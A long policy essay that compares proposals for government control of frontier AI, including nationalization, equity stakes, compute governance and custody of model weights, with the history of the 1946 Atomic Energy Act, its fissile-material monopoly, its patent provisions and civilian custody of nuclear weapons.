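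In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) says the owners should get no compensation. He calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. It is doubtful that the Act allows this. It lets the president direct what companies produce and for whom, but the power to requisition property lapsed in the 1950s, and the Fifth Amendment requires payment when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court also stopped Truman in 1952 when he seized the steel mills without authority from Congress. A new statute could authorize nationalization, but the government would probably still have to pay the owners.

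Aschenbrenner and Ackerman agree that private executives should not command such a weapon. They would also put it in the same hands at first, since nationalized companies would belong to a government whose intelligence and defense agencies already want their products. Ackerman also worries about the industry's ties to these agencies, describing AI as "embedding itself within the Security State". He therefore needs to specify which part of the government would take over, as the May–Johnson bill shows. That bill also put the program under public ownership, but the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists complained that the public would have had no way to control it.

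Others want the public to have a stake in the companies without a government takeover. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Senior administration officials have talked to companies about shares or a cut of the profits, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered a 5 percent stake. Owning half of a company would probably give the government substantial influence over its policy. A 5 percent stake would bring income but very little control, so it would address complaints about who gets rich from AI but not the question of who decides how to use it.

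### No state project at all

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, opposes both outright government ownership and equity stakes or profit-sharing. His paper *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* calls the first "hard" nationalization and the second "soft" nationalization. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work because many firms can try them. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and in his view they would have political reasons for choosing badly. He also fears for free speech, since AI systems now produce and carry so much of what people read. He thinks taxes and rules that apply to everyone could deal with the real dangers.

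The June directive supports part of this view. Thierer, who had published his essay four days earlier, called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". A government that can switch off one company's product over a complaint from another company's chief executive can also reward its friends. State ownership would increase the risk of favoritism if the officials who regulated the industry also held shares in some of its firms.

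The cybersecurity specialist Christopher Soghoian makes a more practical objection to the NSA's plans. He told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research that Americans had stopped, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while Chinese models are, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. The Chicago scientists made much the same argument about the physics of the bomb in 1945. They were right, but the Soviet Union still needed plants and years of work to use that physics. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

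AI companies have themselves asked for regulation. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on a single day at the start of December. Amodei wants federal rules for every frontier company, though Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his ideas were received coolly outside Anthropic. In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Rules like these are compatible with private ownership, and Thierer might accept some of them if they applied generally.

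But opponents of a state project still face the question of control, because somebody in the government will decide how to use privately owned models even if Congress never nationalizes a company. Officials have already commanded models that the government does not own. If the Pentagon follows NSPM-11, it will also have systems that their makers cannot withdraw or alter without permission, which is close to holding them.

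### Where the views part

These views divide on four points, and each has a counterpart in the law of 1946.

The most basic disagreement is over whether frontier AI should be a monopoly. Aschenbrenner wants the leading American efforts to merge and then keep superintelligence from hostile states. Ackerman would put the companies under public ownership. Thierer wants many competing firms, and Chessen and Martell want the technology to spread through the whole economy. The Energy Department bills would leave the models with their owners unless Congress later decided otherwise. The 1946 Act gave the government sole ownership of fissile material, and anyone who wants a similar monopoly in AI has to specify what it would cover, such as weights or chips.

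Custody concerns who physically keeps the model weights. Aschenbrenner would move the work to a guarded site. Kwon and Jensen would have soldiers guard sites that companies continue to run. A civilian agency could keep the weights and release them to the armed forces on the president's order, as the Atomic Energy Commission could with bombs. The June shutdown took only a few hours because Anthropic still ran the models on servers it controlled. NSPM-11 is meant to deny vendors the ability to shut down military systems.

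The third point is how independent the controlling body should be from the president. A defense project would answer to him through the secretary of defense, and Clayton's task force reports to him directly. Supporters of a commission would give its members fixed terms and some protection from dismissal. Aschenbrenner thinks an unbroken chain of command is a safeguard, but someone who fears that a president might misuse a frontier model would see it as the main danger.

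Finally, they disagree about oversight, meaning who outside the controlling body can find out what it is doing and object. Harrigan would send reports to the armed services committees, some of them in a classified annex. Chessen and Martell would run most of their program in the open. Ackerman complains that the public cannot see what the companies are doing, but the same is true of the NSA, which had been reviewing unreleased models for months before a reporter described the reviews.

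## Government ownership of fissile material, and whether AI has an equivalent

In 1946 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission title to all fissile material, the one substance that every bomb needed. It put ores, research and machinery under lighter rules. Anyone who wants a state monopoly in AI would have to find something that every frontier system needs and that the government could own.

### What the Commission owned

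The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the United States, including any produced later. The Commission had to pay people who already owned some. A university could keep plutonium in its laboratory with permission, but could not own it. The definition covered plutonium, enriched uranium, and any other material that the Commission found could release substantial energy in a chain reaction, so the Commission could extend its monopoly without a new vote in Congress.

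The Commission also owned every plant that could make the material, except research equipment too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies such as General Electric, which ran Hanford, could keep operating the plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract the work without permission. Anyone who ran an unauthorized plant or kept unauthorized material risked five years in prison, and much more if the aim was to help a foreign country.

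Congress regulated uranium ore less strictly than fissile material. Private companies could look for ore and mine it, and needed a license only to sell or ship it once it was out of the ground. The Commission could guarantee them a price, and it could not demand reports that would discourage prospectors. On public land, the government reserved the uranium for itself, and if it took the ore, it paid miners for their work but not for the ore's value in the ground. Congress could allow this because someone with a truckload of ore would still have needed a plant like Oak Ridge to turn it into a weapon.

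The Commission could distribute fissile material for research, medical treatment and licensed industrial uses. It could not give any applicant enough to build a bomb, and it had to take material back from anyone who broke the safety rules or used it for an undeclared purpose. Before licensing an industrial use, the Commission had to report to Congress on the likely social, economic and international effects, then wait through ninety days of congressional session.

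### Why both sides accepted a monopoly

Proposals for government control of fissile material predate both the May–Johnson bill and the McMahon bill. According to EBSCO, the 1944 draft from Vannevar Bush's office already gave a commission power over transfers of fissile material, all production plants, and any experiment that used a significant amount of the material. Both bills kept these powers. In his letter to McMahon, now at the Truman Library, Truman added an argument about fairness to the one about safety, calling the benefits of atomic energy "the heritage of the people" and saying they should be distributed as widely as possible.

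The government already owned nearly everything, so Congress could set up a total monopoly while taking very little from private owners. Andrew May told the House in July 1946 that the bill would move $2.25 billion of property from the War and Navy Departments to the Commission (Congressional Record, 1946). Taxpayers had paid for all of that property.

Agreement on the monopoly made the dispute over who would run it much more serious. If a few companies or universities had owned reactors, a physicist whom the Commission turned down could have asked one of them for plutonium. Under both bills, a single body would be the only source of the material, and it would also own the plants, pay for much of the research and license industrial uses. A bad appointment, or a commission focused only on bombs, would have affected the whole field.

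Some members of Congress thought this was too much power for anyone. Dewey Short, a Missouri Republican, told the House that the Commission would have "the power of life and death over private industry". Forest Harness of Indiana wanted to send the bill back to committee and rely on the president's wartime powers in the meantime. That would have left the monopoly with the Army, so he objected less to the monopoly than to making it permanent. Jerry Voorhis, a California Democrat, answered Short that the bill assured every American business an equal opportunity to benefit from atomic energy. He was right that the Commission had to offer licenses to all qualified applicants, but the Commission would also decide when a use of atomic energy was ready to be licensed.

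### The patent fight

Private business fought hardest over patents, one of the few kinds of private property that the monopoly affected. To get a patent, an inventor must publish a description detailed enough for a skilled person to copy the invention. Any foreign government could therefore have learned a better way to separate uranium by reading the patent on it.

The Manhattan Project had run into this problem. *Patents and Atomic Energy*, by Newman and Miller, recounts the testimony of Captain Robert Lavender, the chief patent adviser to Bush's office. Lavender told the senators that the government had filed patent applications covering the atomic bomb. The Patent Office kept them in separate safes. McMahon asked why anyone needed to patent the bomb. Lavender explained that outsiders would start filing applications as soon as the bomb went off, and he wanted the government to have filed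 first.

Section 11 of the 1946 Act treated inventions according to their use. Nobody could patent a device useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. The law revoked existing patents on such devices, with compensation. Anyone who invented one had to report it to the Commission within sixty days and could apply for an award. A device with other uses kept part of its protection. For example, the owner of a high-vacuum pump patent could still enforce it against ordinary manufacturers, but not when someone used the pump to produce fissile material. Scientists doing atomic research could build and use patented equipment without paying royalties.

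Peaceful inventions, such as a small reactor to drive a ship, could still be patented. But the Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest", and any company with an atomic license could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty. This compulsory licensing, which Truman had asked for in February, caused most of the anger. Fritz Lanham of Texas, who had served on the House Patents Committee for more than twenty years, said the section would "sovietize" American patents. A former assistant commissioner of patents told May's committee that the section had been copied from the Soviet constitution.

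Harness made a better argument. An inventor may pay for many failures before something works, and investors accept that risk because a patent lets them keep rivals out for a time. Under compulsory licensing, a rival could share in the success without paying for the failures. Rivals would also have less reason to look for another way to do the same thing, since they could take a license. The National Patent Council, which represented small manufacturers, raised a stranger worry. It asked whether the whole copper industry would fall under the Commission if someone proved that copper was fissionable. Legally it might have, though physicists had no reason to expect such a discovery.

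Newman and Miller, who had drafted much of the bill, replied that the government was the only lawful user of a bomb or a production plant, so an inventor who received fair payment lost little of practical value. This argument is convincing for bombs but less so for power reactors, where inventors hoped for a private market and the Commission might set the royalty lower than buyers would have paid.

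The House replaced the section with one that had no provision for secrecy, even though it had voted for the death penalty for disclosing atomic secrets. The conference committee adopted the Senate's version. According to Miller's account, quoted in Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, defended that version after studying the House's objections. He concluded that only the Senate's text would keep the secrets and serve the public in a field that taxpayers had paid to develop.

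### The retreat of 1954 and 1964

The U.S. government's ownership of fissile material could not stop other governments from making their own. The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in August 1949, three years after Truman signed the 1946 Act. The monopoly did keep private Americans from producing fissile material, but by the early 1950s many people considered this a drawback.

In *Atomic Energy and Free Enterprise*, a speech he gave as Eisenhower's attorney general, Brownell (1957) said that other countries had begun to develop atomic power. Their electricity cost more than America's, so reactors could compete with coal there sooner. By 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union were making real progress. According to an Idaho National Laboratory history, someone once described the American monopoly as an island of socialism, which was awkward for a country urging free enterprise on others.

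The Commission itself asked for an end to the federal monopoly. *Power from the Atom*, a newspaper report from April 1953, reported that it would recommend this with the approval of Eisenhower and the National Security Council. According to TIME's *The Atom*, the Commission wanted to let companies build and run reactors and buy, lease or borrow the material for them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made most of these changes. It let companies own reactors under license, but the government kept title to the fuel and charged for its use, as FEE, a free-market outlet, complained. The bill passed the House by 231 votes to 154 and the Senate by 57 to 28, so the monopoly still had many defenders.

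When Congress ended the government's monopoly, it feared that the firms that had operated the government's plants would dominate the new industry before anyone else could enter it, because they already had trained staff, secret data and years of experience. The 1954 Act therefore required the Commission to offer commercial licenses to all qualified applicants and to ask the attorney general for antitrust advice before granting one. For five years the Commission could also still make patent holders share important inventions. Brownell thought these safeguards adequate, and by the end of 1956 the Commission had given more than 1,000 people and firms access to technical information. But he admitted that commercial atomic power was "still but a hope", so there was hardly any competition yet to show whether the safeguards worked.

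In 1964 Congress let private companies own the material as well, and it gave utilities until 1973 to stop leasing their fuel. The government kept the enrichment plants, so a utility could buy its own uranium but had to pay the Commission to enrich it. Enrichment was the hardest step to repeat, and the government controlled the rest through licenses and inspections. Ordinary reactor fuel also contains too little uranium-235 to explode, which made private ownership much less frightening than it had seemed in 1946.

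### What made fissile material controllable

Four things made the government's monopoly on fissile material practical. The material was scarce, and the plants that made it were too large to hide. Nobody could copy it, since a second kilogram took about as much work to make as the first. The government also already owned the plants.

Fissile material was scarce more because it was hard to produce than because uranium ore was rare. During the war Groves tried to buy up the world's best ore, and he expected the Soviet Union to be short of it for many years. Soviet prospectors found enough, but building the plants to turn it into fissile material took longer.

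| | Scarce? | Visible? | Hard to copy? | Government property already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material in 1946 | Yes, a few plants made all of it | The plants were | Yes | Almost all |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, a few firms make them | Large data centers are, single chips are not | Yes | No |
| Model weights | Only until someone releases or steals them | No | No | No |
| Research staff | Yes | Mostly | People are, their ideas are not | No |

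Model weights are what a government would most like to own, but they are the part of AI least like fissile material. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the theft would not show up in an inventory as missing plutonium would. The Commission could recall material from a careless laboratory, but nobody can recall a file from the internet. Meta found this in 2023, when someone posted the weights of its LLaMA model about a week after the company had begun sharing them with approved researchers. People can also recover some of an expensive model's ability without stealing anything, by training a cheaper model on its answers.

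Unreleased weights are easier to control, as long as they stay on guarded servers and customers can only query them. That is why the June shutdown of Anthropic's models worked. But outsiders know little about how well the companies protect their weights, so Aschenbrenner's doubts about their security rest more on judgment than on measurement. A state monopoly would also have to begin before a model's weights are released, and it could not control the many capable models that anyone can already download.

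Research staff are scarce and fairly easy to identify, but a government cannot own them. The 1946 Act came closest to controlling people in two lesser-known clauses. One required contractors to keep employees away from restricted data until the FBI had investigated them. The other barred Americans from taking part, even indirectly, in producing fissile material abroad. American export rules have had a clause similar to the second since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

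These rules worked better in the atomic case because knowledge was of little use without fissile material. A physicist who left Los Alamos could do little with what he knew without plutonium, which the Commission controlled. An AI researcher who leaves one company can join another that has plenty of chips. Ideas also spread faster than people do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports Toby Ord's conclusion that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

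### The case for controlling computing power

Chips are the closest match to fissile material. They are physical objects that buyers cannot copy, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia dominates design, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates production but depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues base their case for "compute governance" on these facts, since data and algorithms cannot be controlled in the same way.

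A rough calculation shows why the amount of computing matters. The ATOMIC Act's threshold for training an advanced model is 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so a single chip would need nearly 8,000 years to reach the threshold. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 such chips, along with a large building and a great deal of electricity. Uranium enrichment was similar in that a single laboratory instrument was harmless, because making a bomb took a plant that was hard to miss.

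Control over chips would also remain useful after someone stole a model's weights. The thief would still need computers to run the model, and thousands of them to run it on the scale that a government or a large company can.

The 1954 arrangement may be a better guide than the 1946 one. For ten years the government owned reactor fuel and leased it to companies that owned their reactors. Many AI developers already rent their computing from cloud providers, so a government could require those providers to report very large training runs, or to cut off a customer who broke the rules, without owning the chips. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 model in general terms, as private development under a single federal regulator. It gives the Atomic Energy Commission more credit for safety than it deserves, since Congress later abolished the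 Commission partly because it was promoting the industry it regulated. It also leaves out that the Commission could withhold fuel it owned, whereas an AI regulator would start without that power because private companies already own the chips.

### The case that the comparison misleads

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that no input to AI is as controllable as plutonium. It argues that chipmaking will not stay concentrated, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and it cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American controls. Chips are much easier to smuggle than plutonium because they are not radioactive and millions of people handle them lawfully.

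Export controls on chips have also been less firm than the controls of 1946, which barred the Commission from giving fissile material to any foreign government. The United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed the sales again that summer. Unlike plutonium, which had no ordinary trade, chips earn a great deal of money, so officials will always face pressure to allow more exports.

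Better methods could weaken control further. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, the developer with 29,000 chips would need only about 3,600 after three years. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but much more slowly. A legal limit on computing would therefore have to be lowered regularly, and each reduction would bring smaller companies and universities under it.

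AI Frontiers adds that AI has no critical mass. One crude bomb changes a country's position, whereas a slightly better model is usually only slightly more useful. This is a fair objection to copying the rule that no applicant could have enough material for a bomb, because that rule relied on a physical threshold. Regulators could still choose a threshold for convenience, as they do with speed limits. The essay also treated a decisive breakthrough as speculative, which was easier to justify in June 2025, before the NSA asked three companies to pause work on codebreaking.

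AI also has far more uses than fissile material, which may be the strongest reason to hesitate over a monopoly. Short exaggerated when he said the Commission would have the power of life and death over industry, because hardly any industry used plutonium in 1946. A government that owned all advanced computing could seriously harm hospitals, banks and newspapers by refusing to supply them. Who ran such a monopoly would matter even more than it did in 1946.

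Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is worth making even where it fails, because we still learn something from finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is reasonable, but most of the works she reviews offer arguments and historical cases, and nobody has yet run an inspection system for chips on the scale of the nuclear one.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The short gap between American and Chinese models is the evidence people cite most about chip controls, but it is hard to interpret. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so the public can get something close to what the leading companies were selling a few months earlier. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without four years of controls, so the controls may have worked better than it suggests. The usual estimates also compare only released models, and the gap to the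 unreleased models that the NSA has been examining is probably larger.

A count of chips would be more informative. Manufacturers know roughly how many advanced chips they have made, and inspectors could compare that total with the number in known data centers. A control system could survive smuggling that scattered the missing chips in small lots, but it would have failed at its main purpose if someone had gathered 30,000 of them in one unreported place.

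Researchers could also test how quickly a limit on computing goes out of date. They would choose a dangerous ability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software, and measure each year the least computing needed to produce a model with that ability. A slow decline would strengthen the case for controls on chips. If the amount fell by half every few months, the controls would provide only a short delay, and the government would have to decide in advance how to use it. If a Chinese company trained a leading model entirely on chips made in China, American control of the chip supply would no longer be enough, however well officials enforced it.

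## Whether civilian custody restrained the military

From 1947 the Commission held the country's finished atomic bombs and its plutonium, but Section 6 of the Act let the president order the Commission to hand bombs over to the armed services whenever he thought national defense required it. Four presidents used that power in stages, and by the spring of 1967 the Commission had no finished weapons left.

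### Truman's refusal in 1948

At first, the Atomic Energy Commission had few weapons in its custody. At a White House meeting on April 3, 1947, Truman learned that the country had about 13 bombs, that none was assembled, and that no competent team was available to assemble one. The written report left the number blank, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, told Truman the figure aloud. Truman was shocked, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified account by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

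The services had wanted some of the bombs from the beginning. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces could be ready at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs needed constant inspection and were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. He wanted the inspectors to be people who could also improve the design.

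Bradbury was right that the services were inexperienced. In early 1948 the Air Force could count on only two assembly teams, and each needed 24 to 36 hours to assemble a bomb, according to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a study for a research institute that works for the Pentagon. But the services were inexperienced partly because they lacked access to the weapons. Alex Wellerstein points out in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that even the empty casings were restricted data, so the FBI had to investigate crew members before they could look at one.

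Tension over Berlin made the question of custody urgent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Defense Secretary James Forrestal that they could not promise "prompt nor effective employment" of bombs they did not hold, according to a history excerpted by CrimeReads. In May 1948 officers and commissioners spent several days together in New Mexico, where Kenneth Nichols, by then a general, appealed to unity of command. He said authority should run in one line from the president to the fighting unit, because when two masters control a function, someone may fail to act out of confusion. Donald Carpenter, an arms company executive who had replaced Brereton, proposed that the military hold the bombs and let the Commission's scientists inspect them. Lilienthal refused, conceding only that the Commission could not keep custody of bombs at overseas bases.

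On June 24 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe without any atomic bombs. He told Forrestal in July that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop one. On July 21 he heard Forrestal and Lilienthal argue over custody of the bombs. Forrestal warned that in a surprise attack the country would depend on one organization handing the bombs to another, and that crews needed to know the weapon and its defects. He admitted, though, that the services would need four months to get ready. Lilienthal answered that the bomb was a unique instrument with the widest political consequences. Truman agreed. Arms Control Today (2025) quotes him as saying that atomic bombs were not military weapons but were "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". Two days later he rejected Forrestal's request for military custody.

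Truman had mixed motives for refusing to give the military custody of the bombs. His formal letter cited public policy, the link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the world situation. He told Forrestal privately that the coming election had also influenced him and that they might look at the question again afterward. He had also lost patience with the services, which were fighting one another over money and missions. That May he had given each of the Joint Chiefs a written reprimand, and his budget director, James Webb, told Lilienthal that handing bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. The election probably mattered least, because Truman refused again in April 1949, when it was over.

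### How the bombs passed to the services

The fissile core of early bombs sat in a removable capsule, so the Commission could give up custody gradually. Without the core, the rest of the bomb, including the casing, explosives and electronics, could not produce a nuclear explosion. On June 14, 1950, Truman gave the services 90 assemblies without cores for training. After the Korean War began later that month, he let them store more of these assemblies overseas. By the end of July there were 89 in Britain, and in August the Navy put 15 aboard the aircraft carrier Coral Sea. The cores stayed in the United States under the Commission, ready to follow by air.

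Even in the United States, the Commission's custody was becoming nominal. At one storage site, known as Baker, eleven Commission employees supervised about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected, repaired and practiced assembling the bombs. In March 1951 the Commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told the Military Liaison Committee that the idea of Commission custody was empty because the military already did so much of the work.

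A few weeks later Dean found out that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for complete bombs. He telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided to transfer nine by the time he saw Dean on the afternoon of April 6. Truman assigned them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, as his representative, and the Air Force moved them to Guam in June. Truman did not authorize anyone to use them, but Dean still thought the transfer ended civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve.

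Truman never handed over more than those nine. But in September 1952 he accepted principles that gave the Defense Department custody of all weapons abroad and as many at home as readiness might require. Dwight Eisenhower took office four months later and began to apply the principles. In June 1953 he released enough cores to match the assemblies on Guam and the carriers.

By then the two agencies were arguing about how quickly a presidential order could reach a storage site. The Commission estimated twelve minutes. Deputy Defense Secretary Roger Kyes objected that this assumed ideal conditions and ignored the difficulty of reaching many people at scattered sites in an emergency. His reasons for wanting custody were much the same as Forrestal's, but the Soviet Union now had bombs and aircraft to carry them, so the danger of a surprise atomic attack was no longer theoretical.

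Wainstein gives the number of weapons that each side held, from which the military share follows:

| Year | Commission | Armed forces | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | None |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | None |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2 percent |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | Under 1 percent |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34 percent |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39 percent |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54 percent |
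| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68 percent |

Eisenhower approved large-scale dispersal of nuclear weapons to bases at home and abroad in December 1954. The following August he made an exception for weapons of more than 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. These could go to military bases and ships, but the Commission would keep custody, so it had to send civilians to live beside them. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained that a civilian aboard a warship, however well disguised, would give away what the ship was carrying. In 1956 the Commission agreed to make the commanding officers of ships its custodians, and in 1957 it did the same at every other base with high-yield weapons, so its custody no longer kept these weapons from the officers in command.

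In April 1956 Eisenhower also arranged for the Commission's entire remaining stock to pass to the military automatically if a senior commander declared a defense emergency. A 1960 revision left that decision to the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority. In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the services custody of every dispersed weapon, whatever its size. After this transfer, the military held most of the stockpile. The Defense Department's history puts its share at about 82 percent, while Wainstein's figures for that year come to 68 percent.

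The Commission resisted once more in February 1961, when its acting chairman held up Eisenhower's last dispersal order, partly because he thought it was eroding civilian control. President Kennedy approved most of the order in May. Five years later the Commission itself proposed giving up the weapons it still held, about 6 percent of the total. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, saw no practical purpose in keeping custody of them at sites the military ran, and giving them up would save 36 positions and $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

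### Whether it made a difference

On one reading of this history, civilian custody kept the decision to use the bomb with the president before anyone had formally given it to him. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, argues that Truman controlled the bomb's use in practice because the armed forces did not have the weapons. In May 1948 Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall, who had helped draft the May–Johnson bill, asked who could authorize an atomic attack and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might do so on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. The National Security Council first put in writing that September that the president would decide.

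The Arms Control Association argues that the president's authority was never in dispute, because the Constitution makes him commander in chief. He could certainly have forbidden an attack. But Royall's question shows that a senior official was unsure whether anyone needed to ask the president first, and that uncertainty made it important who had the bombs.

It is much harder to show that custody prevented an attack. No commander is known to have tried to use a bomb without permission in those years. Wellerstein suspects that if Truman and Lilienthal had been less cautious with the bomb, the results in Europe or Asia could have been disastrous. That is plausible, given how heavily the Air Force's war plans relied on early atomic attacks, but Truman's own reluctance to use the bomb would explain why no attack happened nearly as well as his custody rules would.

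According to the second reading, custody was a formality that gave way under pressure. Wellerstein finds that it ended through many small decisions rather than a single one, and he gives three connected reasons. The Soviet threat made speed seem more important. Later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal, who believed that an agency's first years would settle its powers for good. Designers began to seal the core permanently inside the weapon, which left no separate capsule for civilians to keep. Wellerstein adds that the designers could have chosen other designs if civilian custody had still been a priority.

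The Commission had reached a similar conclusion by 1961. According to its account of the dispute, which the White House aide Sam Belk summarized in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, any concerted effort to invoke civilian control had ended in the spring of 1956. Belk thought the Commission still wanted the weapons and had chosen a "rather poor way of saying it".

The political scientist Peter Feaver offers a more general explanation in *Guarding the guardians* (1992), which uses custody as its main case. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off otherwise, but measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. Civilians can exercise what he calls assertive control, involving themselves closely in military operations to prevent unauthorized use, or delegative control, leaving more to the officers so that the weapons will be ready. Leaders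 tend to delegate more when they fear a surprise attack and less when they distrust the military. This fits the record well. Truman distrusted the services and had little reason to fear a Soviet atomic attack, while Eisenhower, a former general, faced a growing Soviet bomber force.

Each reading is correct for part of the period. Until 1951 civilian custody was a real barrier, because an officer who wanted to use a bomb would first have had to take its core from a civilian agency. By 1957 military commanders were acting as the Commission's custodians, so the barrier was mainly a formality. By then Eisenhower had also given commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons to defend American airspace, so the military was gaining some authority over use as well as custody of the weapons.

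Control of the weapons remained in question after civilians lost custody of them. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft on fifteen-minute alert. They recommended fitting every weapon there with a permissive action link, a lock that opens only with a code, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered this done. A crew with a bomb on its aircraft then could not set it off until someone higher up sent the code. According to the Defense Department's history, the Pentagon had won custody but was "soon to lose the war for control of nuclear weapons". The locks achieved much of what Lilienthal had wanted from civilian custody, without the delay of a handover.

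Custody had another weakness: the president could end it with a signature. It helped a president who distrusted his generals, but it did not restrain one who trusted them or protect against one who misused the bomb himself. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* calls civilian nuclear command precarious because presidents may make concessions to military expertise. Eisenhower made such concessions when he dispersed the weapons. The services told him how quickly they needed them, and the Commission, which had no war plans of its own, could rarely prove the services wrong.

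### The hydrogen bomb as a second test

Supporters of the McMahon bill had hoped that civilians would also be more cautious about which weapons to build. The Soviet Union's detonation of an atomic bomb in August 1949 tested that hope. Some physicists, led by Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted an urgent effort to build a hydrogen bomb, in which an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite the fusion of hydrogen. Its explosive power had no obvious upper limit and might be a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

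The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Conant, Enrico Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi were members. Eight of its nine members met in Washington from October 28 to 30. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told them he thought the weapon's value was mainly psychological. The eight advised against an all-out effort to build it, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

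Members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee gave different reasons for opposing the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never produce it. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to renounce it as part of a pledge that other countries would join. The same report recommended making more fissile material and developing smaller atomic bombs for the battlefield, so none of them opposed nuclear weapons as such.

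The commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed going ahead, while Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean were in favor, though Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union privately first. The commission, which was supposed to give the president civilian advice, therefore gave him two opposite recommendations.

McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Truman on November 21, 1949, he argued that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got it first. He saw no moral difference between one very large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. This was consistent with his position in 1946, when he had argued about who should control the program and had never promised to keep it small. But many of the scientists who had supported him then had expected civilian control to produce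 restraint.

The Joint Chiefs also came to support the project, saying it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have such a bomb. Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. On January 31, 1950, they brought him a recommendation to go ahead, though Lilienthal still had grave doubts about it. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and announced that day that work would continue. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons.

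Civilian control made some difference here. The law guaranteed that scientists with no stake in a military service would advise on the weapon, and their objections reached the president before he decided. A technical board under the May–Johnson bill might have given similar advice, but only to part-time commissioners. But the outcome depended on fear of the Soviet Union, which civilians felt as strongly as soldiers did. Two of the weapon's most determined advocates, McMahon and Strauss, were civilians in offices that the 1946 Act had created. The general who spoke to the scientists in October was noticeably less enthusiastic than either of them.

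### Who builds and who holds warheads today

Civilians still build every American warhead. After Congress abolished the Commission, its weapons work went to a short-lived successor agency and then, in 1977, to the Energy Department. Since 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent agency within the department, has run it. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts, Sandia designs most of the rest, and workers at the Pantex plant in Texas assemble the weapons. The Air Force and the Navy hold the roughly 3,700 finished warheads on missiles and submarines and in guarded bunkers.

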